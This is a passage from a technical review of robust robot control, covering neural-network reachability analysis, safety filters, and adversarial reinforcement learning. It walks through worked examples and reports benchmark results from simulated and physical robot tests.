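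Researchers use grid solutions as the reference for newer methods, although grid solutions also contain errors. Feng and colleagues compared a grid solver with their own neural method on a four-variable game in which a car avoids a person who can turn faster. In 20,000 simulated games, the grid solver's value function classified 1,569 starting states as safe even though the solver's own policies then produced a collision. The neural method made 206 such errors. It made the opposite error slightly more often, classifying 35 safe states as unsafe, compared with 10 for the grid solver.

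### Fitting the equation with a neural network

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V. The networks in these studies typically have three layers of 512 units, or less than a million weights. Training needs no examples of correct values. It draws random states and times, about 65,000 per update in the experiments of Givens and colleagues, and measures how badly the network violates

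max( ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − l(x) ) = 0,

where τ is the time remaining and H is the max over u of the min over d of ∇V·f. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation with the rule that failure is permanent. The left-hand side is called the residual, and training reduces its average size.

Because the residual contains ∇V, the network must get the slopes of V right as well as its values. DeepReach uses sine waves as its basic units, which represent slopes well but tend to ripple near kinks. Feng and colleagues saw such ripples when they trained a version of DeepReach to steer a quadrotor through a gate, and the network failed to find the safe region near the opening.

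A solution can also be wrong even when its average residual is small. The false solution min(|x|, 1 − |x|) from the earlier game on a line satisfies its equation everywhere except at three points, which random sampling would almost never hit. DeepReach starts training near the final time, where V = l, and gradually extends the training backward in time. This ties the solution to known values but does not rule out such errors.

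### Training the players and the value together

Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator, not ∇V or the equations of motion. ISAACS (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains three networks at once. A critic estimates the safety margin that follows from a state and both players' actions, a controller is trained to raise that estimate, and a disturbance is trained to lower it. Oh and colleagues train their walking robot's controller this way. Their disturbance acts after receiving the controller's action, and it learns faster than the controller so that it stays close to a best response. Under suitable conditions this two-speed training converges to a local equilibrium, but a very different disturbance might still do more damage.

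These methods usually add a discount factor, because the undiscounted recursion does not by itself pull successive estimates together. The discount can turn an unsafe state into a safe one. The discounted recursion is

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min( l(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ).

Suppose a robot has a margin of 1 for the next n steps, after which failure is certain and the margin stays at -0.5. The true value is -0.5, but the discounted value is 1 − 1.5γ^n. With γ = 0.99, this is positive when failure is more than 40 steps away, so the state wrongly looks safe. With γ = 0.999, the same error occurs beyond about 405 steps. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid the trade-off by solving one time slice at a time. Each value is a weighted average of the known value at the next time slice and the unknown value at a nearby state in the current one. The averaging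 makes the estimates converge without a discount, but the formulation has no opponent.

Gameplay filters, which Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues developed from ISAACS, add a check while the robot is running. They simulate the fallback policy against the learned disturbance, faster than real time, and allow the task action only if the simulated game ends safely. This can catch an error in V, but it cannot reveal an attack that the learned disturbance does not include.

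### Adding examples from adversarial planning

MADR keeps DeepReach's residual and adds training examples that a planner finds by search. From a random state, the planner simulates 100 variations on a sequence of controls, keeps the best, and repeats this ten times. The simulated opponent always pushes in the direction that lowers the current estimate of V fastest. The largest safety margin the planner achieves becomes a training target for V at that state. In a second set of simulations, the planner searches for the most damaging disturbance against a controller that follows the current V. If both searches were perfect, the true value would lie between the two results, because the opponent in the first may be weak, which can make the result too high, and the controller in the second may be weak, which can make it too low.

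Teoh and colleagues tested the result in a game between two wheeled robots with six state variables in total. The last column below shows how often a pursuer using the grid solution caught each evader, from 100 starting states that were barely safe according to the grid solution.

| Method | Share of states it calls unsafe | Reported overlap with grid solution | Evader caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid solution | 7.51% | 1.000 | 10% |
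| MADR | 7.82% | 0.997 | 17% |
| DeepReach | 4.60% | 0.969 | 71% |
| ISAACS | 0.37% | 0.928 | 60% |

The overlap scores make the weaker methods look better than they are. They measure the overlap of the safe sets, which fill more than 90% of the region, so even a method that labeled every state safe would score about 0.92. ISAACS identified at most 5% of the unsafe states. The capture rates are more informative. They show that even the grid policy loses some games that its own value function predicts it would win.

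MADR also did better than ISAACS with a simulated 13-variable quadrotor in wind, staying safe in 98.9% of 100,000 flights, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS. On physical wheeled robots, the games lasted far longer than the three seconds the value function V was trained for. A distant pursuer cannot force a capture within three seconds, so V is of little use for steering it. Teoh and colleagues therefore added a second policy that keeps the pursuer close to the evader until a capture becomes possible. With this addition, the MADR pursuer caught an evader using the grid solution after 37 seconds on average, compared with 31 seconds for a pursuer using the grid solution. These averages cover only six starting positions.

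A small drone also flew against a humanoid robot steered by a person. As pursuer, the drone followed behind the humanoid and at one point lunged at its abdomen. As evader, it flew low and sidestepped, but the humanoid's knee sometimes hit it. The value function treated the humanoid as if it could move like a drone, which made the drone more cautious than necessary. The results are six example runs with no success rate, so they show that the policy can run against a human-controlled opponent but not how often it wins.

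### Learning without spatial gradients

The method of Feng and colleagues requires neither accurate slopes nor two policies learning against each other. It relies on bang-bang control, so it applies when the actions enter the equations of motion linearly.

To choose the controller's action, the method simulates two short steps for each component of the action, one with the component at its upper limit and one with it at its lower limit, while the other components stay at a baseline. It keeps the limit that leads to the higher V. It chooses the disturbance the same way, but keeps the limit that leads to the lower V. In the one-variable example at x = 1, u = 1 leads to x = 1.2 and u = -1 leads to x = 1.0. V is higher at 1.0, so the controller takes u = -1. For the disturbance, d = 0.5 leads to x = 1.15 and the other limit leads to x = 1.05. V is lower at 1.15, so the disturbance is d = 0.5.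 An action with 79 components needs 158 simulated steps, whereas trying every combination of limits would need about 6 × 10^23.

A policy network then learns to copy these choices by supervised learning. States where both limits lead to nearly the same V get less weight in training, because the better choice there is uncertain. Half of the value network's training targets come from applying the recursion for a single step with the probed actions. The other half come from following the learned policies for up to five steps and recording the smallest margin along the way.

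Training runs backward through time in windows, each with its own networks. The last window starts from V = l. After training each window, the method simulates games to the window's end and corrects V where it disagrees with the outcome, with an extra penalty for states wrongly classified as safe. It then freezes the window's networks and uses them as the starting point for the preceding window. Errors can still pass from window to window, but the targets no longer shift while an earlier window trains on them.

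The baselines below are DeepReach with planner-generated examples and a reinforcement learning method, in that order, except in the last row.

| Test | State variables | Opponent | Gradient-free method | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass on a narrow road | 10 | None | 99.7% of runs succeed | 2.5%, 3.5% |
| Quadrotor flies through a gate | 13 | None | 4.8% of random starts stay safe | 0.6%, 0% |
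| Network of linked variables | 40 | None | 2.3% false-positive rate | 2.6%, 23.3% |
| Network of linked variables | 80 | None | 2.1% false-positive rate | 2.1%, 25.6% |
| Two pursuers chase an evader | 10 | Yes | Catches a planning evader in 88% of runs | 36% for planning pursuers |

The quadrotor's low rate is mostly due to gravity, which makes failure unavoidable from most random starts. A separate planner that the team tuned carefully managed only 2.1%. In the two-car test, the paper reports a false-positive rate of 100% because of the way it counts. Every starting state was safe, so only the states from the 286 failures in 100,000 runs could enter the calculation. In the network tests, which have a known exact solution, the method was about as accurate as DeepReach with planner examples.

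The 80-variable result therefore shows that the method scales, but not that it can handle an opponent at that scale. The largest two-player test had ten variables and no exact solution. In that test, the learned evader escaped the planning pursuers in all 50 trials, and the learned pursuers caught the learned evader in 42%. These figures only compare specific policies, so a stronger pursuer or evader could still exist.

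Each change to the method lowered the two-car success rate from 99.7%. Using one network for the whole horizon instead of a separate one for each window reduced it to 9.3%, and removing the correction at the end of each window reduced it to 65.6%. Replacing the probes with policy-gradient training gave between 81% and 92%, depending on the length of the simulated runs.

Restricting the players to extreme actions can cause errors when time moves in discrete steps. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot on a knife-edge ridge, which falls off if it steers fully left or right. With no opponent, the restriction can only make the computed value too low, which is a conservative error. With an opponent, it also rules out intermediate disturbances that might be worse, so the value could be too low or too high. Shorter time steps reduce this problem, but more of them are needed. In the two-car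 test, halving the step from 0.05 to 0.025 seconds lowered the success rate to 82%.

For a test on a physical car, the networks received a 128-by-128-pixel overhead image of the nearby track and the car's speed and steering. The imagined opponent could push the car sideways and weaken its controls. In simulation, a badly tuned racing controller collided in 56% of trials on training tracks and 48% on new ones. With the safety filter, it had no collisions in 50 trials, at average speeds above 9 metres per second. After further training on smaller tracks, a radio-controlled car completed ten laps of a new track without a collision, at 1.07 metres per second. Without the filter, it collided three times on its first lap. The filter worked despite a delay of about 50 milliseconds and an inaccurate model of the car. An external camera system supplied the car's position, and there was no rival on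 the track.

### Contests with unlimited noise

If random noise has no upper limit, no state is completely safe, and the players can only change the probability of failure. *Risk-Minimizing Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Game via Path Integral Control* (Patil, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) solves a class of such games by simulation. The agent minimises, and the adversary maximises, a cost equal to η times the probability of failure, plus a penalty on the agent's effort, minus a penalty on the adversary's effort.

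In general the equation for the game's value J is nonlinear. Writing J = −λ log ξ makes it linear if the noise and the effort costs are in the right proportion. For one variable with motion u + d plus noise of variance σ² per unit time, and effort costs R_u u²/2 and R_d d²/2, the condition is

σ² = λ(1/R_u − 1/R_d).

Since λ must be positive, effort must be penalized more heavily for the adversary than for the agent. The solution ξ is then the average of exp(−cost/λ) over simulated runs in which neither player acts and only noise moves the system.

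Suppose λ = 2, η = 4, failure is the only other cost, and 30% of the runs without control fail. Then ξ = 0.7 + 0.3e^(−2) = 0.741, and the value is J = 0.60. When both players act optimally, the probability of failure falls from 30% to 0.3e^(−2)/0.741, or 5.5%. The same kind of simulation can estimate the slope of J, which gives each player's best action.

This approach needs no grid and no training, and a graphics processor can run the simulations in parallel while the contest is under way. Patil and colleagues apply it to a disturbance problem and a pursuit game. Its main restriction is the condition on the costs, which excludes an adversary whose control cost is lower than the agent's in any direction. The simulations can also become inefficient when the penalty for failure is very high. If η is 20 times λ, a failed run counts about 2 × 10^(−9) as much as a run that survives at no cost.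 If only one uncontrolled run in a million survives, the average then depends almost entirely on runs that the computer will rarely produce.

### What a learned safe set certifies

The recursion proves safety only if V is exact and the disturbance stays within its assumed limits. A trained network only approximates V, so researchers test it by sampling. Feng and colleagues look for a threshold such that, with a confidence of 1 − 10^(−10), at most 1% of the states with V above it lead to failure. About 2,300 random starts without a failure would be enough, because a set with a 1% failure rate would pass that test less than once in ten billion attempts. For the quadrotor, their network classified 3.73% of the state space as safe, and a set covering 3.65% passed the test. No region from either baseline passed.

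Such a certificate applies to the average over random states. A safety filter intervenes at the boundary of the safe set, so a robot whose task policy drives it toward that boundary may spend much of its time there, where small errors in V change whether a state counts as safe. The robot's failure rate could then be well above 1%. In a game, the test also depends on the disturbance policy used in the simulations. If that policy is learned, the certificate covers only that opponent, not every opponent within the limits.

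The limits on the opponent are also an assumption, and for some learned models it is unclear what they should mean. For example, a model that predicts the effect of a robot arm's actions from camera images has no variable for wind or friction. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* instead lets the opponent alter the model's prediction, but only within a range that past data make plausible. An unrestricted opponent can produce physically impossible accidents, which cause the safety filter to reject good actions. A filter that used the restriction reduced a real robot arm's failure rate from 44% to 13%.

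### Making the errors conservative

Classifying a safe state as unsafe reduces performance somewhat, but classifying an unsafe state as safe can cause a crash. DeepReach penalises both errors equally. Givens and colleagues change the training so that errors tend to be of the first kind. Their network computes V as l(x) minus a positive quantity, so V can never exceed the current distance to failure. The training loss pushes ∂V/∂τ − H below −ε, where ε is a small margin, instead of toward zero. This alone would favour a network that classifies every state as unsafe, so a second term keeps V as high as the margin allows. When they left out the second term, the network did classify every state as unsafe.

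They prove that the exact solution of the modified problem lies below the true value by at most ετ. It therefore never classifies an unsafe state as safe, and with ε = 0.02 and one second remaining, it underestimates the safety margin by at most 0.02. The trained network only approximates that solution. If its residual were at most δ everywhere, raising the safety threshold by δ times the horizon would restore the guarantee, but no finite sample can show that this bound holds everywhere. With 200,000 samples, they can say with 99.9% confidence that it holds on 99% of the domain.

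In Air3D, ConDR misclassified 0.09% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.22% for DeepReach and 2.66% for MADR. In runs that started from states the grid solution had confirmed as safe, a simple pursuer caused collisions 0% of the time with ConDR's filter, 4.6% with DeepReach's and 9.0% with MADR's. The filters intervened about equally often. The game was harder when the network used all six coordinates of the two aircraft. In that version, a learned pursuer caused collisions in 7.8% of runs from safe states with ConDR's filter and 9.8% with DeepReach's. MADR's poor results here may partly reflect shorter training, since Givens and colleagues trained it for 15,000 rounds in the six-coordinate game and Teoh and colleagues used 150,000 in theirs.

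The margin also protects against an inaccurate model. If model error changes H by at most ε, a network that meets the stricter target still satisfies the original condition. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed, collision rates stayed roughly level until the mismatch was about as large as ε, then rose.

### Acting on an estimated state

All these filters look up V at the current state, which a real robot can only estimate. In the one-variable example, a robot that estimates its state as 0.45 may be at 0.55, where the worst disturbance can force a failure. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, simulated Air3D with large sensor errors and a pursuer that always made the worst turn for the evader. When the initial uncertainty was small, the evader collided in 31.4% of runs with no filter and in 30.4% with a standard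 filter that treated the estimate as the true state.

The proposed remedy includes the estimate and its uncertainty in the state of the game. Besides physical disturbances, the opponent can then choose misleading measurements within limits set by the current uncertainty. The failure region also grows by κ times the standard deviation of the position estimate in its most uncertain direction. With κ = 3, the collision rate fell from 30.4% to 2.5%. It was 0.3% or less when the robot started out less certain, because the filter then acted more cautiously. The filter intervened in more than 90% of runs.

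A fixed safety margin around obstacles is a simpler alternative. In a test with a simulated car that drove away from its positioning beacon, the standard filter collided in 61.3% of runs. A fixed margin large enough for the greatest possible uncertainty prevented every collision, as did the new filter. However, the filter with the fixed margin was active 49% of the time, compared with 29% for the new filter, which could activate later because it predicted how the uncertainty would grow along the route.

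The guarantee applies to one instant at a time. If the estimator's uncertainty estimate is correct and V is positive, the probability that the robot is in the failure region is at most e^(−κ²/2), or 1.1% for κ = 3 and a position in the plane. The bounds for 90 separate instants add up to 100%, so the result puts no useful limit on the chance of a collision during a whole journey. The extra variables also require much more computation. The simulated car has three state variables, but the game has nine because describing the uncertainty takes six more. A drone that had to estimate all twelve of its variables would need 78 more to describe the uncertainty, for a total of 90.

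## Simulation experiments with a trained disturbance

A safety filter needs a value function and corrects a task policy while the robot is running, whereas robust training is meant to build the protection into the policy. One neural network learns to control a simulated robot while a second learns to push the robot or alter its actions, and the second receives the negative of the first's reward. After training, the first network runs alone.

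### From H-infinity control to neural networks

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya introduced this approach in 2005 and called it robust reinforcement learning. Their method learns to play the H-infinity game from experience. An actor chooses the control, a "disturber" chooses the disturbance, and a critic estimates the value of the game.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to deep neural networks. Both methods are now dated, but the 2017 method, known as RARL, is still the usual baseline for new work.

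RARL treats an error in the simulator as an extra force. Suppose a simulated cart has a mass of 1 kg but the real one weighs 1.2 kg. A motor force of 6 newtons accelerates the real cart at 5 metres per second squared instead of 6. The simulated cart would also accelerate at 5 if a force of 1 newton opposed the motor. A policy that can handle every such opposing force should therefore also handle the error in mass.

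Training starts with two random networks, one for the controller and one for the disturbance. The controller trains for several updates while the disturbance stays fixed, and then the disturbance trains while the controller stays fixed. This cycle repeats 100 times for a simple pendulum and 500 times for the other robots. Both networks observe the full state and act simultaneously. The designer chooses where the disturbance may push and how hard.

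Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 50 training runs per method. The returns below are for the best policy from each method when nothing pushes the robot. The standard method is TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that RARL also uses to train both of its networks.

| Robot | Where the disturbance pushes | Standard training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
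| Inverted pendulum on a cart | Centre of the pendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three-link swimmer) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

RARL's best policies were 7% to 8% better on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and about the same on the rest. Its average over all 50 runs was higher on all four harder tasks, so part of the benefit was more reliable training.

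To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues froze each policy and trained a disturbance against it. RARL policies kept higher returns than standard ones, although this test favoured them because they had trained against similar disturbances. The team also changed the robots' mass and the ground friction without retraining the policies. RARL policies did better for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

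The learned pushes often exploited the cart's motion. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the disturbance pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay underneath. A push the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have recovered by slowing down.

Because this disturbance has no body, it can push on a foot without having to reach the robot or keep its own balance, and a badly timed push has no consequences for it. A wrestler faces all those limits, but can also grip, trip or block, which a force on a foot does not reproduce. The tests with changed mass and friction involve no opponent. These experiments are therefore evidence of robustness to the pushes and physical changes that the researchers tried in simulation, but they do not show how a policy would perform against an opponent that has a body and plans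 its actions.

### Altering the robot's own actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the opponent interfere with the robot's commands instead of pushing its body. In one version of their action-robust decision process, the robot executes a mixture of two actions,

(1 − δ)u + δd,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. In the other version, the opponent's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability.

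For example, suppose a motor accepts commands from -1 to 1, the agent chooses 1 and the opponent chooses -1. With δ = 0.1, the motor always receives 0.8. If the opponent instead takes over with probability 0.1, the motor receives -1 on about one step in ten and 1 on the rest. The average command is 0.8 in both cases, but in the second the disturbance comes as occasional full reversals.

With these models, the designer does not have to choose where to push the robot. However, the opponent can only do what the robot's own motors could do, and Kamalaruban and colleagues note that action mixing therefore cannot represent the outside forces in RARL. They also report that Tessler and colleagues proved that applying ordinary gradient steps for deterministic policies directly to the mixed-action objective is suboptimal. Tessler and colleagues nevertheless used such steps in their experiments.

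### Why taking turns can destabilise a system

In 2020, Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar examined RARL on linear systems with quadratic costs. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2020 study's finding that training can become unstable even in this simple setting.

The H-infinity game for x' = x + u + d shows how this can happen. With γ² = 2, the saddle point is u = -4.45x and d = 2.22x. Suppose training starts without a disturbance. The controller learns ordinary optimal control, u = -2.41x. If the disturbance then tries d = cx, its payoff from x = 1 is

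(6.83 − 2c²) / (2(1.41 − c)).

This grows without limit as c approaches 1.41, where the state stops returning to zero. The disturbance therefore has no best response, and its first turn of training drives the system to the edge of instability.

Starting with a more robust controller avoids this failure. For u = −kx, the disturbance's payoff is bounded if the worst energy ratio, (1 + k²)/(k − 1)², is below 2, which requires k > 3.73. If the controller starts at k = 4, the disturbance's best response is c = 2.29, and the controller's best response to that is k = 4.45, which is already very close to the saddle point.

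But starting with a very cautious controller can also fail if each side fully optimises in turn. From k = 10, the disturbance responds with c = 3.48. The controller can then lower its cost without limit by reducing k toward 4.48, where the state again stops returning to zero. This happens because the H-infinity game subtracts the disturbance's effort from the controller's cost, so while the disturbance's rule stays fixed, the controller benefits from letting the disturbance continue indefinitely.

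Unequal update rates solve this problem. If the disturbance finds its best response again after each small controller step, the controller follows the slope of its worst-case cost, as in Danskin's theorem. For this system, that cost has a single minimum at k = 4.45, so sufficiently small steps reach it from any start above 3.73. The fast-learning disturbance that Oh and colleagues used for their walking robot works on the same principle.

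This remedy requires more simulation. Gu, Jia and Choset (2019), in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead updated both networks from every batch of experience, which halves the number of simulated episodes. They tested the policy on a physical pendulum with two motors on the same axis, one for the controller and one for the disturbance. The policy needed further training on the hardware, so the transfer from simulation was not zero-shot.

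### Adding noise to escape false solutions

Training can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. In an example from Kamalaruban and colleagues, the controlled agent chooses u to maximise

J(u, d) = u²d² − ud,

and the opponent chooses d to minimise it. The saddle point is (0, 0), where J = 0. At u = 1 and d = 0.5, J is -0.25 and both slopes are zero. The opponent cannot improve on its choice, but the agent has made the worst possible one, since moving to either u = 0 or u = 2 would raise J to 0. With a slope of zero, a gradient method has no reason to move.

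Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small steps, both ordinary gradient training and the extragradient method get stuck this way whenever ud starts above 0.5. Their remedy, Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to the parameters at every update, and they prove that this noise moves the players away from these false solutions on average.

The experiments used eight MuJoCo robots, action mixing with δ = 0.1, and five training runs per robot. After training, the robots' mass and the friction were changed. The noisy method was more robust than the two gradient methods, and it worked on the inverted pendulum, where the original action-mixing method had failed.

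Kamalaruban and colleagues also added the same kind of noise to ordinary training without an opponent. The resulting policies were at least as robust as those from the gradient methods with an opponent, so much of the improvement may come from the noise rather than from solving the game more accurately.

### How strong the disturbance should be

The controller learns little if the disturbance is too weak, and nothing if it is so strong that the robot falls whatever the controller does. When Wu and colleagues trained a simulated walker with RARL, the disturbance was too strong, and in many of the states the walker visited it had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed. Pinto and colleagues set the force limit separately for each robot, and Gu and colleagues adjusted theirs until the controller could reach its normal return despite the disturbance.

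A single limit on disturbance strength may not suit every state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot crossing a narrow bridge. A strong disturbance is useful on open ground, where the robot can recover, but it could make crossing the bridge impossible.

Their method limits the damage instead of the force. For each state and action, let V₀ be the best attainable return without an attack, and V₁ the best attainable return under the strongest allowed attack. An attack preserves a share α of the reward if a policy that adapts to it can still earn at least

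V₁ + α(V₀ − V₁).

If V₀ is 100, V₁ is 20 and α is 0.6, a return of at least 68 must still be possible under the attack. The true values of V₀ and V₁ are unknown in practice, so a critic estimates them for a slightly older copy of the policy. The critic compares 40 attack strengths and finds the strongest that should still allow the target return. Training then samples mostly weaker attacks than that, with occasional stronger ones.

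In a small grid world with deadly cells, a standard worst-case planner became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. The reward-preserving version, with α = 0.3, reached the goal. Schott and colleagues then trained HalfCheetah against attacks on its sensor readings. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. They used only one robot and three training runs per setting. They have not yet tested the neural-network version against forces or other changes to the physics.

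### Overfitting to one opponent

A controller can become very good against the disturbance it trained with but remain weak against others, as in Littman's soccer experiment. Alternating training may not fix this. In the runner's game, the runner may switch sides each time the blocker does.

One remedy is to train against a population of disturbances, drawing one at random for each episode. If the runner faces blockers at -0.5 and 0.5 equally often, always going to one side passes only half the time, so training no longer favours that side. But training doesn't favour randomising either, because always choosing 1 earns exactly as much against this fixed population as tossing a coin. A new blocker could still exploit a runner that always chose 1. A population covers more attacks, but it does not guarantee a minimax policy unless it also keeps adapting.

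Schott and colleagues tested a related idea in HalfCheetah, varying the strength of the attack instead of the network that chooses it. Policies trained at one constant strength did well at that strength but often poorly at much higher or lower ones. Policies trained at randomly drawn strengths were robust over a wider range. The reward-preserving method with α = 0.6 did better still at every strength tested, and also had a higher return with no attack.

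### Choosing when to attack

A robot that is pushed at every step may also learn to be too cautious, crouching and moving slowly even when nothing is pushing it. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the attacker choose at each step whether to attack, with a fixed penalty each time it does.

The experiments used controllers trained for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The attacker could distort the robot's sensor readings and motor commands, and weaken or strengthen its joint torques. It was rewarded for making the robot tilt, spin or fall, so the game was no longer exactly zero-sum. The attacker rarely attacked on flat ground. In one example, it waited until the robot was about to climb a flight of stairs, then made the robot fall with a few well-timed attacks.

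Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 made attacks rarer and improved the controller, but raising it further to 10 left too few attacks to learn from. Zhang and colleagues also trained controllers against an attacker that acted at every step. Those controllers performed worse as the attacks grew stronger. In undisturbed conditions, they performed worse than controllers trained only with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random.

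Zhang and colleagues then ran the walking policies on the physical robot, with 20 attempts on each type of ground.

| Ground | Domain randomisation | Selective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

In total, the robot succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts after domain randomisation and in 90 of 100 after training with selective attacks. In a separate test, it completed a 48-second dance with the attack-trained controller but lost its balance after 26 seconds with the domain-randomisation controller.

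The real-world tests are stronger evidence than a higher return in MuJoCo, because nobody had programmed the real terrain into the simulator. They show that training against a simulated attacker can help a robot cope with difficult ground. It is a different problem to cope with a person trying to knock the robot over, who, unlike stairs, can adapt to its weaknesses.

### What robustness costs

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measures how much normal performance a policy loses when it trains against the strongest attacks. The attacker alters the robot's observations, not its body or actions. The table compares standard and attack-trained policies with no attack and under the most damaging of six attacks.

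| Robot | No attack, standard | No attack, attack-trained | Worst attack, standard | Worst attack, attack-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2101 | 79 | 1001 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 2095 | 336 | 1270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 1412 | -213 | 1079 |
| Ant | 5381 | 1709 | -3107 | 1648 |

Robust training reduced the normal return by between 32% and 72%. If every episode had either no attack or the worst one, attacks would have to occur in more than 44% of episodes for the attack-trained Ant policy to have a higher average return than the one trained without attacks, and in more than 74% for HalfCheetah. A designer may still prefer the robust policy if a single failure could injure someone or destroy the robot.

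Robustness and performance may still be compatible despite this loss. Li and colleagues study sensor errors that are too small to change which action is best, so in principle one policy can be optimal both with and without an attack. They argue that the loss occurs because the strongest attacks create many poor solutions where gradient training gets stuck. They propose adjusting the attacker's strength during training to make these solutions easier to escape.

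Penalty methods discourage the policy from changing its action much when its observations change slightly, without training an attacker. The weight of the penalty determines how much normal performance the policy gives up. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) proposes adjusting that weight automatically, raising it when the policy falls short of a robustness target and lowering it when the policy meets the target. These methods protect against faulty observations, whereas a push changes the robot's actual state.

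### Learning the worst case without a second policy

For attacks on actions, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, replace the opponent's network with a critic that assumes the worst. If an attack can shift each component of the action by at most ε, the critic learns

Q(x, u) = r(x, u) + γ min over |d| ≤ ε of Q(x', π(x') + d),

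where x' is the next state. The minimum appears at every future step, so the critic accounts for a whole sequence of attacks and not just the next one.

A one-step example shows how this changes the choice of action. Suppose an action u between 0 and 1 earns a reward of u, and anything above 1 earns nothing because the robot falls. Without attacks, the best action is 1. If an attack can shift the action by up to 0.2, choosing 1 can lead to a fall, so the worst-case critic favours 0.8, which guarantees a reward of at least 0.6.

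In theory, repeating this update and then improving the policy converges to the best worst-case policy. The neural version is approximate, because it searches for the worst d by gradient descent and may miss it. The neural version also keeps an ordinary critic to estimate performance without attacks. When the two critics would move the policy in conflicting directions, the method removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. Leaving out this step reduced Ant's return under the strongest attack from 2853 to 2127.

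Nie and colleagues trained each method at least ten times. Each cell in the table below gives the return with no attack, followed by the return under the strongest attack they tried. The standard method is TD3, a successor to DDPG. The action-mixing column shows the better score of Tessler and colleagues' two versions in each case.

| Robot | Standard | Random noise on actions | Action mixing or replacement | Worst-case critic |
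|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

Agents trained with the worst-case critic scored highest in every case, including with no attack, so robust training does not always lower normal performance. Agents trained alongside an opponent did far worse, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, where they learned little even without attacks.

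However, much of the gain under attack came from simpler changes. Adding random noise to the actions during training nearly tripled Ant's return under the strongest attack. On the other three robots, the worst-case critic improved on random noise by less than the reported variation. The strongest attack came from the same type of critic that Nie and colleagues used for training, so a different search might find more damaging attacks.

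### RACER and a test with new disturbances

Wu and colleagues return to training with two networks. Their method, RACER, changes the disturbance's reward from −r to −(r + R), where R measures how far the robot has moved beyond chosen safety limits. For example, R increases when the walker's torso drops below a height of 1.2. The disturbance therefore loses reward when the robot is close to falling, which discourages it from keeping the robot in states where the robot can learn little. In a test on the walker, easing off in risky states produced higher returns than ignoring the risk, while attacking harder in those states made training much less stable.

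RACER also changes how the critics learn. It builds on SAC, a standard algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimation. Disturbances can widen the gap between the two estimates. If one is 100 and the other is 60, SAC uses 60, which may be far too low. RACER penalises gaps that are large relative to the typical size of the estimates.

After training, Wu and colleagues froze each controller and trained a disturbance to defeat it. The table gives average returns over five training runs, with standard deviations. QARL is an earlier method in which the disturbance starts out partly random and gradually becomes less random. The SAC controller faced no disturbance in training or in the test.

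| Method | Walker (run) | Hopper (stand) | Cheetah (run) | Cart and pole (balance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no disturbance | 261 ± 56 | 119 ± 160 | 275 ± 62 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| Langevin dynamics | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

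RACER had the highest average on every task, but five runs are too few to be confident about the differences. Its lead of 42 points over RARL on the walker is only about 1.4 standard errors. On the hopper, the variation between runs was as large as the average return. Langevin dynamics did worse than RARL on all four tasks, despite its earlier success. However, the comparison was uneven because the Langevin disturbance acted through the robot's own motors during training, while the RARL disturbance applied outside forces.

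The results for the critic penalty also suggest that chance played a part. In a separate test, a penalty weight of 0.0001 improved the score on all four tasks compared with no penalty. A weight of 0.001 lowered all four scores, and 0.01 raised them again. With five runs per setting, random variation is a plausible explanation for this pattern, though a real effect could also produce it.

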